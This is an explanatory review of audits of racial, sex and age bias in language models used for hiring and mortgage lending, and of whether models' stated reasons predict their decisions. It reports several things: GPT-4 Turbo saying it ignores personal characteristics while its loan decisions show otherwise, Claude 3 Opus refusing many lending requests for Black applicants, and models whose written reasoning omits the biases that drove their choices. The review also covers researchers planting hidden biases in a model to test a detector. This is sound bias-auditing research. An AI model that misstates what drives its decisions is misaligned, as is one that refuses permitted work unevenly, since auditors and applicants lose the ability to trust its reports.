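In a September 2026 audit, Vohra and Ravikiran tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3 and found no significant gaps in any format. The models shortlisted 56% of the hiring applications, and the rates for Black and White names differed by 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Black names scored 0.047 points higher on the five-point scale, a difference that would have been significant on its own but was not after correction for the number of comparisons. The hiring results come from only 12 different résumés, each under 40 names, so they provide little evidence about unusual careers or occupations.

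In November 2026, *Can AI Judge You?* added MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra, along with the older GPT-OSS-120B. The study compared Indian surnames associated with Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups that India's constitution protects, with other Indian surnames. No model showed a significant difference in scores or shortlisting, but scores in single comparisons could still differ widely. GPT-OSS-120B gave one weakened IT résumé 55 points under the name Pooja Nadar, which has a protected-group surname, and 78 under the name Pooja Duraisamy. Nemotron-3-Ultra gave a legal résumé 78 points under a protected-group surname and 55 under another. The researchers picked these cases afterwards, so they aren't evidence of caste bias, but they show that a fair average can hide large and arbitrary differences between two people.

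As of early December 2026, no public hiring audit of Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 or Gemini 4 appears to exist. Results for their predecessors are a poor substitute because gaps can change between releases. In Gao and colleagues' audit, two Llama models released four months apart had racial gaps of −3.01 and −0.16 points, though the models also differed greatly in size.

### Why the results conflict

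Some audits of the same model found opposite biases, so differences between models can't explain every conflict. GPT-3.5 favoured men when Gao and colleagues asked it for yes-or-no decisions, and women when An and colleagues asked it for scores. The two audits used different résumés and prompts, and possibly different versions of the model, so it's impossible to tell which difference mattered.

In Gao and colleagues' audit, GPT-4o-mini advanced women 1.85 percentage points more often than men. *Before a Human Reads the Name* tested the same model on salary estimates for 2,484 résumés, and its estimates averaged $899 higher for the male versions. An employer who used the model for both tasks might interview slightly more women but offer them less money than men.

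The salary study tested five models, each in the role of a regular recruiter and of a senior HR expert. The male version got the higher average estimate in all ten combinations, by between 0.98% and 2.82%. Besides changing the name, title and pronouns, the researchers had added stereotyped wording, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. In a follow-up on 300 résumés, they gave both versions the same wording. The male name, title and pronouns then raised the estimate in three of four models acting as a regular recruiter, and in one of four acting as a senior expert. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the original gap. Much of the gap therefore came from how the résumé described the person rather than from the name, title and pronouns. This matters in practice because real résumés also differ in how they describe people.

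The type of model matters as well. Wilson and Caliskan's embedding models measure how close two texts are, and putting a rare name at the top of a résumé may move it away from the job description for reasons unrelated to any judgement of the applicant. A chat model is instructed to judge the applicant, and its developer has usually trained it to follow fairness norms. The chat models studied are also more recent, so comparing the two sets of studies can't separate the effect of a model's type from that of its age.

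Bias can also depend on whether the model reads a résumé or a summary of it. *Bias in the Tails* found significant differences in hiring scores between race and gender groups when models evaluated the résumé itself. The direction of the bias was also more consistent than when they evaluated a summary.

When a model compares candidates side by side, the order of the résumés can also affect its choice. In *Can AI Judge You?*, all four models chose the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose it less than half the time when it came first. The models Vohra and Ravikiran tested slightly favored the first candidate instead, so an auditor can't assume which position a model favors when correcting for order.

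Evidence on the effect of prompts is less clear. An and colleagues' main prompt gave only the job title, but the pattern remained when they added full job postings, with or without an equal-opportunity statement. That result covers only one model and one task. Other work cited in *Before a Human Reads the Name* found that realistic context could produce gaps that simple anti-bias instructions didn't prevent.

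### Is it enough to remove the names?

Many employers delete names before screening. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested whether the rest of the résumé can still affect the result. They wrote 100 résumés without names for real job advertisements in Singapore, then made 40 versions of each by adding languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies. The additions suggested one of four ethnic groups (Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian) and one of two genders. For example, one version might list Mandarin and a robotics club, while another might list Malay and volunteering at a mosque. Work experience and qualifications stayed the same.

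The models easily identified which group each version suggested. For ethnicity, they scored between 0.925 and 0.997 on an accuracy measure where 1 is perfect. Languages indicated ethnicity, while activities and hobbies mostly indicated gender.

The researchers then had 18 models compare each version with the original résumé, which had no such section. A win counted as 1 and a tie as half, so every group would score 50% if the section had no effect. On average, the highest- and lowest-scoring groups were 6.5 percentage points apart. Chinese men did best and Indian applicants worst. When the models instead scored each résumé from 1 to 100, Chinese men again ranked highest on average, and Malay women lowest. Asking for a short explanation before the decision did not reliably reduce the differences.

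This is good evidence that deleting names doesn't make a model blind to ethnicity or gender, but weaker evidence of how much unfairness results. A robotics club may be relevant to an engineering job, and an employer in Singapore might value Mandarin even if the advertisement doesn't mention it. Tan and colleagues partly answer this objection. They excluded jobs that required a particular language, and the ranking of groups was similar in male-dominated, female-dominated and neutral occupations. The Chinese version also still won most often in all four models they tested with language as the only difference. However, they deliberately chose stereotyped details, and they present the results as a stress test, not an estimate of discrimination in real hiring.

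Another difficulty is that the comparison résumé lacked the whole section, and whether a résumé had the section at all seems to have mattered more than which group it suggested. In the average model, the overall win rate was about ten percentage points away from 50%, while the gap between the best- and worst-placed groups was 6.5 points.

### Can the models judge résumés at all?

A model that gives every applicant 75 points has no decision gap, passes every paired audit, and has an impact ratio of 1, but it is useless for hiring. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) calls this the "Illusion of Neutrality" and argues that auditors should test competence as well as bias.

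Webster audited eight widely used AI platforms with matched résumés and found biases that varied with the job and with the combination of race and gender. Webster then submitted résumés that didn't fit the job, and others with manipulated keywords. Several models that had seemed relatively unbiased failed to distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience.

*Can AI Judge You?* found similar weaknesses in newer models. The researchers built résumés that met a job's requirements, then removed up to three required qualifications. When asked to check the qualifications one by one, MiniMax-M3 detected only 26% of the removals and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 87%. MiniMax-M3 also shortlisted a software engineer every time, with or without three of the required qualifications, although removing them lowered the résumé's average score from 72.0 to 59.5. An audit of the model's yes-or-no decisions for that job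 would have found no difference between any two groups, because it shortlisted everyone, but an audit of its scores might have found one.

### How a tool can pass overall and fail for particular jobs

The audits described so far use invented applicants or experimental screening. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) instead uses records from a tool that employers used, covering about 3.4 million people who sent 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The vendor, pymetrics, had applicants play online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, it trained a model on the game results of at least 50 current employees, and the model then either recommended an applicant or didn't. The results reveal problems that an audit of one model on invented applicants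 can't detect, but they don't measure bias in language models, because the tool was not a language model and did not read résumés.

Across all positions combined, the tool recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. However, people apply to individual positions, and Bommasani and colleagues found larger disparities in some of them. For Black applicants, 10.62% of positions had an impact ratio below 0.8 and a difference that was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Those positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, 5.32% of positions met the same two criteria, and these received 14.74% of their applications.

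For example, suppose 100 Black and 100 White people apply for a warehouse job, and the tool recommends 60 of the Black applicants and 40 of the White ones. For a finance job with the same applicant numbers, it recommends 30 Black and 50 White applicants. It recommends 90 out of 200 applicants from each group overall, so the overall impact ratio is 1. Yet the ratio is 0.6 for Black applicants to the finance job and 0.67 for White applicants to the warehouse job, and the warehouse recommendations of other people don't help those rejected for the finance job.

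Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the university's summary of the study, gives the figure for Black applicants as 26% of applicants. In the paper, 26% is the share of applications, and the share of applicants is 30.70%. The summary also says the system "discriminated" in these positions, which an impact ratio can't establish because it doesn't show whether the games predicted job performance. The data are also incomplete because only about 40% of applicants reported their race.

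### How one vendor can reject the same person everywhere

When someone applied to several employers that used the vendor pymetrics, those employers relied on much of the same evidence. Pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, and 12 of the games were the same for every position. In 42 cases, different companies used an identical model, so an applicant rejected by one was certain to be rejected by the other.

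Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation from the tool. On average, it rejected 41.8% of applications. If every position had rejected people at that rate and the decisions had been independent, only about 3% would have been rejected for all four. Bommasani and colleagues used each position's actual rejection rate instead and found that, for any number of applications, more people were rejected everywhere than independent decisions would predict. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation.

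To check whether this is normal in hiring, the researchers turned to Kline and colleagues' experiment with 108 large companies, in which the number of applicants whom every employer rejected was about what independent decisions would produce. The researchers conclude that the excess may be distinctive of hiring through one central vendor. However, Kline and colleagues designed their invented applicants to be about equally appealing, while real applicants differ in ability. Weak applicants would be rejected repeatedly even if recruiters decided independently, so some of the excess could reflect real differences between people. The shared game results and identical models show that the vendor contributed to the excess, but not how much.

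The researchers also simulated what would have happened if applicants had applied elsewhere. They ran 939 applicants through 495 of the vendor's models, and even the least successful applicant was recommended by 52 of them, though a recommendation only got an applicant as far as a human recruiter. But applicants don't know which models will favour them. When the simulation limited them to positions connected with their earlier applications, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

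## What have audits of lending models found?

Language models released in 2023 and 2024 recommended worse mortgage terms for Black applicants than for White applicants with the same finances. The few audits of newer models find small gaps or none, and some of those gaps favour Black applicants. Lending audits are much rarer than hiring audits, and most cover mortgages in the United States.

### How lending differs from hiring

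Lenders decide what interest rate to charge as well as whom to approve. A model can approve two applicants and still discriminate by setting a higher rate for one of them, which an audit of approvals alone would miss.

Auditors can also compare how well borrowers repaid. If Black and White borrowers with similar finances repay equally well, risk can't justify charging one group more. This check only covers people who got a loan, because nobody knows whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

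Data on race is harder to get. US mortgage lenders collect it so that others can check for discrimination afterwards, but they may not use it in the decision. For most other consumer loans, lenders generally may not ask about race, so an auditor has to estimate it for real applicants or use fictitious ones. A loan file that omits race still contains some information about it, because addresses and incomes are associated with race in the US. A lender can't simply delete these as an employer can delete a name, because it needs to know what the borrower earns and what the property is worth.

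### Mortgage applications with only the race changed

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 real mortgage applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, one for each combination of race (Black or White) and credit score (640, 715 or 790). They assigned the scores themselves because the public records don't include real ones. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate.

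The model approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often and recommended rates 35 basis points higher (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). The gaps were larger for weaker applicants, reaching 13.3 percentage points and 47 basis points at a credit score of about 654. On an average loan of $334,000, the 47-basis-point difference costs about $99 a month, or $35,700 over 30 years.

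Because the researchers also varied the credit score, they could express the effect of race in credit-score points. One standard deviation of credit score, 61 points, changed the approval rate by 4.3 percentage points and the interest rate by 69 basis points:

$$\text{approval: } \frac{8.5}{4.3} \times 61 \approx 120 \qquad \text{interest rate: } \frac{35}{69} \times 61 \approx 30$$

With GPT-4 Turbo, a Black applicant would need a credit score about 120 points higher than a White applicant's to have the same chance of approval, and about 30 points higher to get the same interest rate. The approval figure is so large partly because credit scores had little effect on the model's approvals. The 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo had an approval gap almost four times as wide, but a Black applicant would need only about 67 more points to offset it, because that model gave credit scores far more weight.

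In April 2024, Bowen and colleagues ran the same test on eight models released in 2023 or 2024. The impact ratios below are calculated from the models' approval rates.

| Model | White approved | Black approved | Impact ratio | Extra interest for Black applicants (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 97% | 96% | 0.99 | 19 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 84% | 74% | 0.88 | 24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 7 |
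| Llama 3 70B | 99% | 99% | 1.00 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 74% | 42% | 0.57 | 47 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024) | 90% | 82% | 0.91 | 37 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 87% | 87% | 1.00 | 9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | 96% | 87% | 0.91 | 35 |

All eight models gave Black applicants higher interest rates, including the three with no clear approval gap. Only one model would fail the four-fifths rule. On average, race had the same effect as a difference of about 52 credit-score points for approval and 22 for the interest rate.

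Claude 3 Opus also refused to answer some requests. It answered nearly every application labelled White but only 74% of those labelled Black, even though the researchers tried each request up to ten times. When it refused, it often objected to the mention of race and said that lending decisions should rest on financial criteria, a sound principle that it cited almost only when the applicant was Black.

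A real lender is unlikely to state an applicant's race in the prompt, and less direct signals had much less effect. When the researchers replaced the label with a distinctively Black or White name, GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap shrank to 1.3 percentage points and its rate gap to 10 basis points. When they instead named the city in each state with the highest or lowest share of Black residents, the rate gap was 6 basis points and the approval gap was not statistically significant.

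To test whether risk could explain the higher rates, the researchers used another 1,000 mortgages with real credit scores and repayment records. When the prompt omitted race, GPT-4 Turbo's rates showed no clear racial gap among borrowers with similar finances. When it included the borrower's actual race, the model charged Black borrowers 43 basis points more than comparable White borrowers. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they fell behind on payments. This is only weak evidence against risk as the explanation, because the data are compatible with a delinquency rate for Black borrowers anywhere from about 7 points lower to 9 points higher than for White borrowers.

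### What happens when the prompt says to use no bias?

Bowen and colleagues also asked GPT-4 Turbo whether it would discriminate when evaluating loan applications. It answered that its responses "do not take into account any personal characteristics of individuals", but its decisions on the 1,000 applications contradict that.

The researchers then repeated the experiment, adding the sentence "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question. The approval gap disappeared, and the interest-rate gap fell by about 60%, from 35 to 14 basis points. Black applicants' approval rate rose by about 9 percentage points, while White applicants' barely changed. Interest rates fell for both groups, but by three times as much for Black applicants.

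A second version told the model to comply with fair-lending law. It cut the approval gap by about 70% and the interest-rate gap by about 30%, but the regression results show that it worked differently from the first version. Approvals rose by about 2 points for Black applicants and fell by about 4 points for White ones. Average interest rates rose for both groups, by about 7 basis points for Black applicants and 18 for White ones, but an auditor who looked only at the gap would count this as an improvement.

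The first result shows that GPT-4 Turbo could approve Black and White applicants at equal rates but did so only when the prompt asked it to. A model's statement that it ignores race may show that it can state the right norm, and perhaps follow it when asked, but not that it follows the norm by default.

The researchers tested the instruction on only one model, and they stated race on a line of its own, where it is easy to disregard. They did not test whether the instruction also works when a name or a city is the only clue to race.

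### Interest rates from five open models

In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, Cook and Kazinnik (2025) tested five models that were current in July 2024 and whose weights anyone can download. They simulated 197 applicants resembling real mortgage borrowers and made two versions of each that differed only in race. One prompt gave just the credit score and race. A fuller prompt added income, age, loan amount and two standard measures of debt. In another test, they replaced race with the applicant's university, either Howard, a historically Black university, or Brigham Young, where very few students are Black.

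The table shows the average extra interest for the Black applicant or Howard graduate, in basis points.

| Model | Race stated, credit score only | Race stated, fuller prompt | University, fuller prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59 | 5 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13 | 32 | 16 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20 | 14 | 1 |
| Command R | −97 | 23 | 12 |
| Command R+ | 10 | 16 | 12 |

Cook and Kazinnik cite a study of human lending that found a gap of 6.5 basis points after accounting for similar financial details. Four of the five models exceeded that gap when the fuller prompt stated race, and three did when it gave the university instead. (Cook and Kazinnik write that three exceeded the larger human gap of 13.1 basis points found without those controls, but their table shows only one.) The university is an imperfect stand-in for race because Brigham Young also signals religion, since nearly all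 its students belong to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints.

Giving the models more financial information usually reduced the gap between Black and White applicants, but Llama 3.1 70B's gap more than doubled, and Command R went from strongly favouring Black applicants to charging them more. Approval decisions and prices could also favour different groups. When given only an applicant's race and a low credit score, Mistral was more likely to approve Black applicants than White ones, but it quoted them higher rates.

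Cook and Kazinnik reduced the gaps by changing the models' internal representations. They gave a model pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they said "Black" or "white", and recorded how its internal states differed. They used those differences to calculate a single direction, called a control vector, and added or subtracted a small amount of it while the model processed an application. This cut the average size of the gaps by about a third, and by about 70% in the best cases. With race stated and the fuller prompt, Mistral's gap fell from 14 to 3.9 basis points, but Llama 3.1 8B's hardly changed. They chose how much of the vector to add or subtract by searching for the amount that left the smallest gap, so the method may work less well on new applicants.

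They prefer this approach to instructions because they suspect that a prompt can hide bias without removing it. Hidden bias does no harm to applicants if it never affects a decision, but it could affect decisions again when the wording or the racial signal changes.

### Neighbourhood as a stand-in for race

In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) used neighbourhood as the signal of race and ethnicity. They took real mortgage applications that lenders had denied in 2023, all from areas with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. They then made a second version of each application, set in a mostly White area with a similar income level in the same metropolitan region. The applicant's finances stayed the same within each of the 8,373 pairs.

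Three of the four models denied the version of the application from the minority area more often. Averaged across states and groups, the gaps were 12.0 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 8.8 for a version of that model adapted for finance, and 4.1 for Qwen2.5 7B. The gap for Mistral 7B was only 0.6 points. The largest single gap was 20.6 points, for Hispanic areas in New York under Llama 3.1 8B.

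These figures probably overstate what a lender would see. The prompt gave the area's minority percentage as a number, which is a much stronger signal than an address, and it left out the credit score, so the models had less financial information. Lenders had turned down these applications, and Bowen and colleagues found the largest gaps among weak applicants. The models are small, and either date from 2024 or derive from one that does.

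Anti-bias instructions were unreliable in this study. Telling the models to disregard the neighbourhood cut Llama 3.1 8B's gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points but slightly widened Qwen's. Telling them to act as fair-lending examiners widened the gap for both Llama models. A general instruction to be fair and obey credit law raised Qwen's gap from 4.1 to 6.8 points. These results don't contradict the success with GPT-4 Turbo, because the models and the racial signal were different. Agarwal and colleagues also used a prompt format that the models weren't trained on, which may have weakened the instructions. But a lender can't assume that an instruction that worked on one model will work on another.

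Lenders normally give reasons for a rejection, and the reasons can differ even when the decisions are the same. Mistral denied the two versions at almost the same rate. But among applications it denied in both versions, it gave "Other", a reason an applicant can't fix or dispute, for 51.3% when they were placed in Hispanic areas of New York and 7.7% when they were placed in White areas. In several comparisons, the finance model cited credit history more often for minority areas, although the prompt contained no credit history.

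### Newer models, and sex, age and language

The most recent audits had quite different results. Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant gap between names in lending, just as in hiring. The models rated files with Black names 0.045 points higher on a five-point scale, but the test used only 12 credit files. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) also found no gap in mortgage decisions when only the name changed, though race still affected the models' internal representations.

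*White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) had 18 models score an application for a $10,000 loan from 0 to 100. The application stated the applicant's race explicitly, as in the older mortgage audits. Black applicants averaged 0.94 points more than White applicants. Fourteen of the models scored Black applicants higher on average, while Claude Sonnet 5 scored White applicants higher. Having a degree added 1.54 points, and White men without one had the lowest average of the eight combinations of race, sex and education.

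This fits the pattern in hiring, where newer models slightly favour Black applicants or show no clear gap. It doesn't prove that lending models have improved, because Chupilkin tested only one set of finances, with a fairly ordinary credit score of 680, and the gaps in older models were widest for weak applicants. Neither Chupilkin nor Vohra and Ravikiran asked the models for an interest rate, and all eight of the older commercial models gave Black applicants higher rates.

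Differences by sex are small. Bowen and colleagues found none in GPT-4 Turbo's mortgage decisions, while Chupilkin found an average advantage of 0.53 points for women. The Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (2026) reports that most models chose women slightly more often in paired choices that included loan approvals.

Age has received less attention, but both lending audits that measured it found a disadvantage for older people. GPT-4 Turbo approved 70-year-olds 1.6 percentage points less often than 30-year-olds and charged them 17 basis points more. Chupilkin found a penalty of 0.41 points for applicants described as old.

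*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) found that one model favoured loan applicants who wrote better English and almost never mentioned this in its reasoning. There is little evidence from outside the US. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o in English and Dutch and found that they favoured younger people, women and people with African-American backgrounds when the prompt stated these traits. Those results are for decisions in general, not loans specifically.

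### What lenders use now

None of these audits examined a system that a lender was using to approve loans. Cook and Kazinnik acknowledge that lenders don't normally let a language model make the decision, and Bowen and colleagues don't expect lenders to use a general-purpose model for mortgage underwriting.

*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) found that conventional automated underwriting systems approved minority applicants less often than White ones, even though the systems don't receive the applicant's race. Minority applicants also tended to have lower credit scores and to borrow more relative to their means. Measurable risk factors like these explained most of the gap in lenders' denials, which points more towards disparate impact than disparate treatment. Conventional models can also produce gaps in price. Bowen and colleagues cite earlier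 research in which online lenders' algorithms charged disadvantaged borrowers more.

A more immediate use of language models in lending is checking documents. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on questions drawn from those that loan officers had put to a working chatbot, such as which deposits in a bank statement are unusually large. The best model without added techniques, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 80.8% on a measure that gives partial credit.

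The researchers also inserted deposits that differed only in the payer's name, and asked seven models which ones could be of foreign origin. The models flagged 15.7% of deposits from English names and 74.0% of those from non-English names. They flagged 92.4% when the names were in Arabic, Hindi or Chinese script, but 52.9% when the researchers wrote the same names in the Latin alphabet. The word "could" makes excessive flagging more likely, and an unfamiliar script may be a weak clue to where money came from. But if a loan officer follows up every flag, an applicant whose relatives have Arabic names may have to explain deposits that another applicant would not. An audit of approvals would not detect this difference if both applicants eventually got their loans.

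## Do a model's statements and reasons predict its decisions?

Models' statements can help predict their decisions only if models that say different things also decide differently. Suppose an auditor asks ten models whether race should affect who gets an interview, and all ten answer no. If some favour White names, some favour Black names and some favour neither, the answers can't help the auditor tell them apart. An auditor learns little from a no when nearly every model gives that answer, although a yes would be alarming.

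In the one direct test in the mortgage experiments by Bowen and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo's loan decisions contradicted its answer that it ignored personal characteristics. Psychologists and computer scientists have also compared models' statements with their choices on a much wider range of tasks.

### Models that pass direct questions about bias

GPT-4 did well on existing bias tests in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024). When a question gave too little information to answer, such as which of two unemployed people had not worked hard enough to keep their job, GPT-4 correctly declined to choose 98% of the time. It also overwhelmingly disagreed with statements such as "women are bad at managing people".

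The researchers then gave eight models a task based on the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair social groups with good or bad words. The model receives a list of words and writes one of two names or groups after each. The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no lean. If a model gives all seven wedding words to Julia and all seven office words to Ben, it scores 1. On average, the models showed a significant lean on 19 of the 21 topics. Most of the leans followed the stereotype, but on sexual orientation the models favoured gay people. In one run, GPT-4 paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant words with "black". (The journal *PNAS* published a later version of the study in 2025.)

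Word lists don't test decisions, so Bai and colleagues added tasks that do. In one, GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a Black and a White job candidate, then recommended one for an executive position and the other for a secretarial one. It was more likely to recommend the White candidate for the executive position. This is evidence of a stereotype, but it isn't a paired audit, because GPT-4 wrote the profiles itself and could have made them differ in ways other than race. The task also forced GPT-4 to give one candidate the worse job. The bias shrank when the researchers asked about one person at a time. For example, GPT-4 approved of female students studying science 91% of the time and humanities 100% of the time.

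Could an auditor use the word task to forecast decisions? Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 do both tasks and found that each one-point rise in the word score multiplied the odds of a decision against the marginalised group by

$$e^{0.986} \approx 2.68$$

If the chance of such a decision was 50% at a score of 0, it would be about 73% at a score of 1. But GPT-4 did the two tasks one after the other in the same prompt. Some of the link may come from a model's tendency to stay consistent within a conversation, so a word test might predict résumé decisions less well when they are made in a separate conversation.

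### Does it help if the model reasons first?

*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) repeated the word task on newer models, with and without reasoning before the answer. It tested each of 15 stereotypes 50 times per condition.

| Models | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
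| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Only the first two differences are statistically significant, and the first is hard to interpret because GPT-4.1 and o3 differ in more than reasoning.

Apsel and Jones then tested neutral words with no social content, such as "cause", which usually appears near bad things, and "restore", which usually appears near good ones. Reasoning did not reduce these associations in the same way, so it doesn't seem to weaken learned associations in general. Among the stereotypes, it had the most effect on the link between race and guilt and the least on skin tone, perhaps because "dark" and "light" have many ordinary meanings. Reasoning may help when the model can recognise a stereotype as one, which it might not do when a résumé mentions a mosque or a women's chess club.

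For some models, then, stated principles may predict answers better when the model writes out a chain of thought first. Consistent with this, Vohra and Ravikiran found that a small advantage for Black names in hiring scores almost disappeared when two models reasoned before scoring. Neither result justifies assuming the same of a model that nobody has tested both with and without a chain of thought.

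### From general principles to concrete choices

Gu and colleagues compared models' stated and revealed preferences and found that a model's general answers can mispredict its choices. Across 23 general questions, the gap between how often a model endorsed a principle and how often its choices fitted it averaged 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Both models were most consistent on questions about equality and fairness, where the average differences were 0.20 and 0.25. That is mildly encouraging, but the category has only five questions and concerns how to divide resources. GPT-4.1's differences on those questions ranged from 0.10 to 0.43. A measure that is typically off by 20 percentage points isn't much use for predicting the one- or two-point gaps that hiring audits often find.

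### Can a model name what drove its choice?

An auditor may care more about the model's account of a particular decision than about its general principles. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, used a model's earlier choices to infer what drove a decision and compared that with the model's own account.

Each problem offered two options, such as two drugs, with a rating of low, medium or high on four attributes. Each option beat the other on at least one attribute, so there was always a trade-off. The model chose an option and named the single most important attribute. For each theme and model setting, the researchers used the choices on 400 problems to fit a logistic regression, which converts weighted differences into a probability:

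$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_{f} \beta_f d_f$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model chooses option A, $d_f$ is the number of levels by which A beats B on attribute $f$, and $\beta_f$ is the weight that the model's past choices imply for that attribute. Each attribute contributes $\beta_f d_f$, and the driver is the attribute that contributes most in favour of the option the regression predicts.

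Suppose the weights are 1.5 for efficacy, 1.0 for safety and 0.5 for adherence (how reliably patients take the drug), and $\beta_0$ is zero. Drug A is one level better on efficacy, two levels better on safety and one level worse on adherence. The contributions are 1.5, 2.0 and −0.5, which add up to 3.0 and give A a 95% chance of being chosen. Safety is the driver because it contributes the most. If the model chooses A and names efficacy as its reason, that counts as a mismatch, even though efficacy has the largest weight.

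Freedman and Toni tested the regressions on 100 new problems per theme, using four model families with and without reasoning. The regressions predicted 80.4% of the models' choices. The attribute a model named matched the inferred driver of its choice 61.0% of the time.

The second figure makes the models look worse than they are. The regression predicts the wrong option about one time in five, and its driver then favours the option the model rejected. A model that always names an advantage of its own choice can't match the driver in those cases, so even a model with perfect self-knowledge would score only about 80%. Many other mismatches are near ties. When the driver is calculated for the option the model actually chose, the named attribute differed from it in 42.0% of the cases with the narrowest lead and 11.0% of those with the widest. But an option often has only one or two advantages,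 so a model could match the driver fairly often by naming one of them at random.

In a further experiment, Freedman and Toni found that past behaviour was a better guide to a model's choices than the reason it gave. They took 314 cases where the two disagreed, removed the information about one attribute, and asked again. The choice changed 59.2% of the time when they removed the attribute inferred from past behaviour, compared with 36.0% for the attribute the model had named, so the named attribute was often relevant too.

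The themes were drugs, public policy and software, so the result applies to hiring only by analogy. Models' stated reasons may well predict their decisions better on these themes than in hiring. Safety and efficacy are both respectable reasons for choosing a drug, but post-training discourages a model from giving race as a reason for rejecting an applicant.

### The criteria a model applies to freelancers

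*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* infers a model's criteria from its scores in much the same way. The researchers made 10,800 freelancer profiles by combining every value of each attribute, and paired each profile with 16 project descriptions. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored each freelancer's chance of being hired on a ten-point scale.

A weighted sum of the attributes explained 90% of the variation in scores. Too little experience lowered a freelancer's score by 2.25 points, no track record on the platform by 1.2, and clearly different skills by 0.7. Compared with a European man's name, a European woman's name raised the score by 0.002 points and an Arabic man's name by 0.001. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero.

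Those averages hide differences in how the criteria apply to Arabic and European names. Among freelancers who matched the project perfectly, those with Arabic names scored 0.026 points lower than those with European names. But the penalty for too little experience was 0.071 points smaller for Arabic names, so an inexperienced freelancer with an Arabic name scored 0.045 points higher than an otherwise identical one with a European name. The penalty for having no track record was 0.068 points larger for Arabic names, so a freelancer with an Arabic name and no track record scored 0.094 points lower than the European equivalent.

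These differences are tiny compared with the 2.25-point penalty for inexperience and would matter only near a cut-off. They still show how an explanation can be accurate yet incomplete. "No track record on the platform" may be a true reason for a low score, but it leaves out that the same lack of a track record lowers one applicant's score slightly more than another's. The researchers measured the model's weights and did not test whether it could report them.

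### Finding what the written reasoning leaves out

If an employer gets a written reason with each decision, it may seem enough to read the reasons and look for race or sex. In 2025 Karvonen and Marks reported hiring decisions that differed by race and sex although the reasoning mentioned neither. They had chosen which factors to test by hand. *Biases in the Blind Spot* automates the search for unverbalized biases, in four steps:

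1. **Propose factors.** The researchers sort the applications into groups of similar ones and pick 30 examples. A language model reads these and suggests what might sway a decision, from the applicant's sex to the tone of the writing. It never sees the audited model's answers.
2. **Edit each file both ways.** Another model writes one version that strengthens the factor and one that weakens or removes it. A third model rejects factors whose edits also change something else.
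3. **Compare the decisions.** The audited model reasons about both versions and decides on each. McNemar's test checks whether the discordant pairs lean one way, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of factors.
4. **Check the reasoning.** A further model reads the reasoning in the discordant pairs and judges whether it uses the factor to justify the decision. Merely repeating a detail from the file doesn't count.

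Let $b$ and $c$ again be the numbers of discordant pairs in each direction, and let $m$ be the number in which the reasoning cites the factor. The method reports an unverbalized bias if $b$ and $c$ differ significantly and

$$\frac{m}{b + c} \leq 0.3$$

To save money, it also drops any factor that the model already cites in more than 30% of its ordinary answers.

The researchers tested the method by planting biases in Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, through its instructions. The method caught 34 of the 40 biases they had told the model to hide, and correctly set aside all 40 they had told it to state openly.

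They then audited seven models on 1,336 résumés and 2,500 synthetic loan applications. Each row of the table describes the applicant the bias favours.

| Applicant favoured | Hiring | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 5 models, 2.8 to 5.1 points | 5 models, 1.5 to 2.8 points |
| Black or other minority applicants | 5 models, 2.7 to 5.1 points | 2 models, 2.0 to 6.0 points |
| Members of minority religions | none | 1 model, 3.7 points |
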